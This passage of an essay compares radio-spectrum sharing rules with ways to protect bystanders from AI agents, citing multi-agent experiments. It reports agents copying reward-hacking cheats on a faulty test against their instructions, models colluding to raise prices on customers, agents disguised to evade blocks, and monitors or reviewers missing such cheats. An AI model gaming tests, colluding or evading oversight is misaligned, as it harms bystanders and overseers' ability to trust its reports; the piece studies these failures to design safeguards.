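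Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions support a distinction between private accounts and public pages. In 2016 the court ruled that Power Ventures broke the federal computer fraud law by continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had given permission. In 2022 it found that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn probably did not break the same law. An agent that only reads public pages may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that logs in.

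Under Chesney's reasoning, an agent that identified itself would still need Amazon's permission to enter an account. Identification would let Amazon watch for fraud and hold the developer responsible for mistakes, but it would also help Amazon shut out competitors. A developer that expects to be shut out has a reason to disguise its agent.

Amazon has also faced complaints about its own AI shopping tool. In January 2026 small retailers objected that the tool, "Buy for Me", which places orders on other shops' websites, had listed their products without asking them.

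## Which radio mechanisms would work for AI agents

Website owners already use rough versions of several radio mechanisms. For example, a robots.txt file serves as an etiquette, and a signed request identifies a crawler. To judge whether a mechanism would protect bystanders from AI agents, we can ask what made it work in radio, whether agents meet that condition, and what evidence there is.

The software company ServiceNow calls the telecoms industry's shared spectrum "a powerful analogy" for companies that connect their AI agents, but it is discussing data exchange. Experiments on groups of language models provide more useful evidence. These experiments drew on economics and computer science and did not test radio rules, so any conclusion about a radio mechanism is an inference from their results.

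### How agents differ from radios

Radios harm each other in one way, through unwanted power at a receiver, which engineers can measure, add up and cap. Some harm by agents also adds up, such as the load from requests to a server. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police was a single request, so a rate limit could have stopped it only by blocking all requests.

A radio also makes few choices, such as its frequency, power and timing, and it affects others only through its antenna. An agent can do most of what a person can do with a browser, and many agents can also write and run programs. Radios are physical products that a laboratory can test and that cost money to make, whereas anyone with access to a model can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes.

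Finally, a language model can read a rule and argue that it doesn't apply. A radio doesn't reason about its rules, though a learning radio may find a gap in them by trial and error. The ability to read rules is also useful, because an agent can be given a new rule in plain English, whereas DARPA's engineers needed a special language to give radios new policies.

### Etiquette between copies of one model

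Listening before transmitting works for Wi-Fi because both devices lose their data in a collision, and because random waits keep two identical devices from transmitting at the same time again. Agents that overload a server also lose access when it fails. But copies of one model with the same information tend to make the same choice at the same moment.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, an old computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. When agents had ordinary instructions and no messages between them, groups got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random got stuck in 13%.

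With either of two simple rules, none of Gemini's 20 runs got stuck. One rule had agents sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork, much as Wi-Fi devices do. The other had even-numbered agents reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents reach for the left. A single round of messages before each move hardly helped, but no runs got stuck with three rounds.

Nobody in that game gains by breaking the rule. In *GovSim*, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an agent can gain in the short term by taking more than the shared resource can sustain. In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to that limit. They can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to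 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the lake is empty in the third.

The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. When a selfish newcomer joined four established agents, the rate fell to 33%. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. Agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

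Those models are now old, but later work supports a rule that gives copies different parts. Predicting a copy of oneself helps little when the copy is making the same prediction. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead worked out how to divide the resource from the situation and its own publicly known role. In GovSim, the total gain was 400 with this method and 207 when agents tried to predict one another.

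A written rule is much weaker when agents gain by breaking it and the victim is outside the group. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put language models in charge of two simulated companies that could raise their profits by dividing the market between them, leaving customers, the bystanders, to pay more. The models colluded severely in half of the runs, and a written ban in their instructions did not reliably reduce it. Etiquette for agents, like listen-before-talk, thus seems to offer outsiders little protection.

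### How cheating spreads

Agents that share files or messages can pick up a trick from each other without a person passing it on. Wi-Fi devices don't learn to skip the wait before transmitting by copying their neighbours. At 5 GHz, people spread the practice of disabling radar detection by posting instructions.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. The rate was 94% when a shared record showed that the automatic grader had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

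Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. With warnings from honest agents, the total reached only 12%. The cheating did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem.

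Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the tasks discouraged honesty because every honest program failed the visible test. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a real group of agents, but notes that the strength of the effect is unclear. The agents that found the message board with the tricks had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

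If agents that visit websites share notes, one agent's way around a block could spread to the others. An etiquette that works for single agents may therefore fail for a company's whole fleet.

### Sensing the bystander

A Wi-Fi device can judge from a radar's signal how much its own signal would disturb the radar, because both signals travel the same path. Similarly, agents that overload a server notice the overload, because the server's replies slow down or turn into errors.

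Other harms leave no such trace, and the bystanders are like receivers that never transmit. A website may respond the same way to a false tip as to a true one, and an agent gets no signal from a person whose records it has opened by mistake.

Even server load is hard to sense well when many agents react to the same reading. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When agents based on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 chose A. The ten whose jobs A could not process all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. Agents that could not see the counts finished sooner. The FCC's interference-temperature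 plan had a similar weakness.

### Registers of protected resources

*Cognitive Radio* (Ghosh, 2026), a talk on lessons from television white spaces and later bands, describes the move from sensing to databases as a change from trusting the device to telling it "where and how it may operate". The television databases had to rely on predicted coverage, but a register of websites needs no such prediction because a website has an exact address.

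Deciding what to list is harder. The Philadelphia page was harmless to read but harmful to fill in, so a useful register would have to cover actions as well as addresses. A site's owner might allow reading, forbid automated form submissions and require a person to approve purchases. Many owners would never register, so the default for their sites would matter more than the register itself. Robots.txt allows access by default, but for forms and purchases it would be safer to keep agents out by default, though this would also block many harmless errands. People whose details are in a site's records could not register at all and would depend on the site's owner.

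Registers also go out of date. In another experiment, Ezaki and colleagues made server A fail and then recover, while the agents' status report was always two rounds old. Agents based on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 had to choose a server when A had recovered but the report still listed it as down. With the basic instructions or a reminder of them, no agent tried A in 1,152 decisions. Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that a failed server could recover. The explanation made almost no difference with a compact report, but with a report that dated each server's entry separately, 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of the Haiku agents tried A.

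In this case the old entry only wasted capacity, but an entry that wrongly listed a site as open would harm the site. A register for agents should therefore at least show how old each entry is.

### A thousand agents and one booking site

Suppose a clinic takes appointments through a small public website that can handle 20 requests a second. Patients who book without an agent need at most five of these. The site allows each AI agent one request every ten seconds, and 1,000 people send agents to find an appointment. Even though every agent obeys the limit, together they send 100 requests a second, five times what the site can handle, and patients' own requests fail along with the agents'.

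The problem is worse at peak times than on average. If the clinic releases new appointments at eight o'clock and every agent checks then, 1,000 requests arrive in one second, even though each agent has sent only one.

The clinic could tighten the limit. Dividing the 15 spare requests a second among 1,000 agents gives each of them one request every 67 seconds. A booking that needs five requests then takes nearly four and a half minutes, even when no other agent is using the site. If 2,000 agents arrive, the site still fails. The right limit for each agent depends on how many others there are, as with aggregate interference from unlicensed radios.

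A coordinator like the one at 3.5 GHz would have a count of the agents. If it issues at most 15 grants at a time, each allowing one request a second for ten seconds, the agents together can send at most 15 requests a second. If every agent keeps its grant for the full ten seconds, all 1,000 get a turn in about 11 minutes, while a lone agent at night can start at once. The coordinator would have to run on a separate machine, because the rush at eight o'clock would reach it first. It could give each waiting agent a different time to return.

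Different return times matter because identical agents tend to crowd together. Ezaki and colleagues also tested nine remaining agents with two servers, A and B, that could complete eight jobs in total. After the agents learned that A was working, four of the five models sent nearly all their requests to A. It completed six jobs while B sat idle. They then gave each agent a different random number without saying what it was for. Average completions rose from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol did worse than with no number. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, so it is safer for a coordinator to assign places than to rely on agents to spread themselves out.

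Short-lived grants protect the clinic when something fails. If the site starts having trouble, the coordinator stops issuing grants, and all authorised agent traffic ends within ten seconds, even if no message reaches the agents. If the coordinator crashes, the agents stop, but patients can still book on the website. In either case, people who rely on agents, perhaps because they cannot use the website themselves, lose that way of booking.

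Unlike a Navy ship's radar, which cannot refuse an unwanted signal, the clinic's website can also reject a request that lacks a valid grant, and can do so with little work. This works only if the website can tell agents from people. If 200 of the 1,000 agents pose as patients and each sends a request every ten seconds, they add 20 requests a second to a share of capacity meant for five.

A limit on load also doesn't make the outcome fair. If the clinic releases 40 appointments, the first 40 agents can take them all in under half a minute, before most patients have typed their names. The clinic would have to reserve some appointments for people who book without an agent.

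### Who decides which agents wait

None of these experiments tested expiring grants, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and experience at 3.5 GHz. The evidence on coordinators in general is better. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player gains more by being selfish. They told the models to maximise their own points and tried several ways to encourage cooperation.

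| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Etkin and colleagues' radios could police each other only if the same systems kept meeting, so the fall from 59% to 32% or less when partners change is relevant to them. Agents on a public website rarely meet the same competitors twice.

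A coordinator can help even if it only gives advice. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let GovSim agents elect a leader whose plan guided the harvest but did not bind anyone. The resource lasted 129% longer, and the group's welfare score rose by 55%.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a fishing game write binding laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, laws raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed removing a member, but they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named who would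 be removed.

At 3.5 GHz, a coordinator decides which base stations must leave a channel, without a vote by the stations. Rehm's results partly support that choice, but they suggest that a coordinator needs spare capacity as well as authority. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, 15% of groups succeeded, compared with 27.5% of groups that had a reserve of resources and ordinary voting.

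### Limits outside the agent

A radio's policy engine can block a forbidden transmission because every transmission has to pass through it. A developer can block an agent's forbidden connections the same way, by routing all its connections through one gate. Controlling only the agent's browser is not enough if the agent can write a program that fetches a blocked page without the browser.

Such a gate could improve on the engine that SRI designed for DARPA because it can inspect the agent's actual request, whereas that engine had to rely on readings from the radio's strategy component. The gate can enforce a list of permitted sites, a ban on submitting forms or a spending cap, regardless of the agent's reasoning. However, it cannot easily distinguish a false tip from a true one.

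A second model could judge the content. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But when other agents saw these cheats in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, 34% of those agents cheated too. The reviewer would still protect bystanders by rejecting most cheats, but it would miss more if more agents tried. A reviewer that misses one cheat in 172 would approve an average of 0.4 cheats if 7% of 1,000 agents tried, and about two if 34% did.

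A reviewer can also miss harm that comes later. Rehm asked models to vote on different versions of a law that would remove a member of the group. They approved it in 8% of ballots when a trial run named the member, and in 55% when the removal would happen in a later round and the trial run showed no effect. The gap remained even when the models saw the full program. A gate that approves each of an agent's steps separately could also miss later harm, for example by allowing the agent to save a program that will submit forms the next day.

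### Certification and later audits

The detectors in San Juan passed certification because the laboratory's signal was simpler than the real radar's. Testing agents alone can mislead in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Luna looked fairly honest when it worked alone, but under the same rule it cheated in nearly every case once it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. Even then, a good result may not hold in other settings. In a study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never copied them in Vaid's own tests.

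An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the agents around it. Any of these can change suddenly, and the change could break a certified agent, just as a firmware update broke a certified radar detector. Ghosh lists certification among the unsolved problems for radios that use machine learning.

Audits are more promising. Engineers in San Juan had to hunt for the offending devices, while a developer can search its own records of what its agents did, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. A developer can also withdraw a faulty model from all its customers at once if the model runs only on the developer's computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

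However, an audit may not undo a bad example. When Vaid added a line to the shared record saying that an audit had overturned an accepted cheat and that the cheating agent had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Removing the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

### Shared scores

DARPA could make strong networks help weak ones because it scored all of them and measured the harm to incumbents. A company could do something similar for its own agents by scoring them as a group and deducting points for complaints from websites. But it can't score a competitor's agents, and a person who never notices the harm won't complain. GovSim doesn't show whether a shared interest would protect such a person. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to the resource, so none of them is a bystander.

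Scores can also reward the wrong thing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* that one model earned an average reward of 0.827 without producing any meals, because the scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock. Agents scored on complaints could do well by visiting sites whose owners are unlikely to complain.

The contracts that worked so well in *CoopEval* protect the agents that sign them, but two agents could also agree on terms that benefit both at a third party's expense. The simulated companies benefited at their customers' expense even without a contract.

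### Identity and penalties

Spectrum jail would deter only radios that cannot easily replace their identity. Suspending one copy of an agent achieves little because another copy can take its place, so the penalty has to fall on the person or company behind the agent.

Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests learning from shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity, position and speed. Unlike ships, agents are cheap and easy to disguise. A signature tied to a company's web domain could partly make up for this, especially if sites gave new domains less access until they had built up a record. The company would then lose a valuable record if its agents misbehaved.

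Penalties imposed from outside can work on language models. In the market simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a separate program monitored the public results and applied published sanctions to companies that seemed to collude. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, even though the program never directly altered the companies' decisions. But the program had complete and accurate market data, and neither company could escape penalties by changing its name.

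Agents may be poor at punishing each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents contributed to a common fund, and each agent could pay one token to take three from another member. GPT-4o agents never punished anyone, and the other models also relied more on rewards than on punishment, unlike the people in an earlier experiment. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, 69% of agents contributed little or nothing. These models are old too, but the result suggests leaving enforcement to someone outside the group.

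The table compares the eight mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it needs, judging by radio | Whether AI agents meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | Everyone loses from a collision | For crowding, but not for harm to outsiders |
| Sensing | A signal that shows how much harm a device would do | Only for server load |
| Register | Known users that seldom change | For websites, but not for people in their records |
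| Expiring permission | A coordinator that devices must obey | If sites can tell agents from people |
| Outside limit | A single path for every action | If the developer controls every connection |
| Certification and audits | Realistic tests and a stable product | Poorly for certification, better for audits |
| Shared score | An organiser who measures everyone, including the bystander | Only partly, within one company |
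| Identity and penalties | An identity that is costly to replace | If it belongs to a company or person |

### The case against the analogy

A sceptic could argue that radio regulation works because of physics. Engineers could calculate a threshold for detecting radar, but nobody can calculate how many false tips a police force can tolerate. Governments can also ban the sale of a radio, but they do not license visitors to a website. An agent under pressure to finish a task may treat a rule as an obstacle to get around. The sceptic might add that rate limits, queues and expiring passes are ordinary web engineering tools, and that inventing them did not require radar.

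Much of this is right, and no threshold from radio will help where the harm lies in the meaning of a message. But the failures at 5 GHz had more to do with incentives than with physics, and similar incentives may lead AI developers to build for the test and their customers to switch off protections that cost them money. Agents may also argue their way around a rule, which is a reason to put limits outside them, where their arguments have no effect.

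Speed is a more practical objection. Protecting radar took more than a decade, and Ghosh says regulation of the television bands took so long that industry lost interest. New AI models appear every few weeks. A national certification scheme would probably always be behind the latest models, but a website could start issuing expiring grants without waiting for a regulator.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that whether more capable agents learn to share without any of these mechanisms depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents based on very small language models repeatedly chose whether to try for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Varied agents that learned from experience overloaded it less than agents that tossed a weighted coin when it could serve more than about half of the group, but overloaded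 it more when it could serve fewer. The clinic's website at eight o'clock, with room for 20 of 1,000 requests, is far into the scarce range. The coin-tossing agents also had an advantage, because Johnson had set the coin's odds using the capacity and the number of agents, which a coordinator would know but a visiting agent would not.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most points. Without any mechanism, the gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2% of the maximum. With mediators or contracts, it rose to almost 100%.
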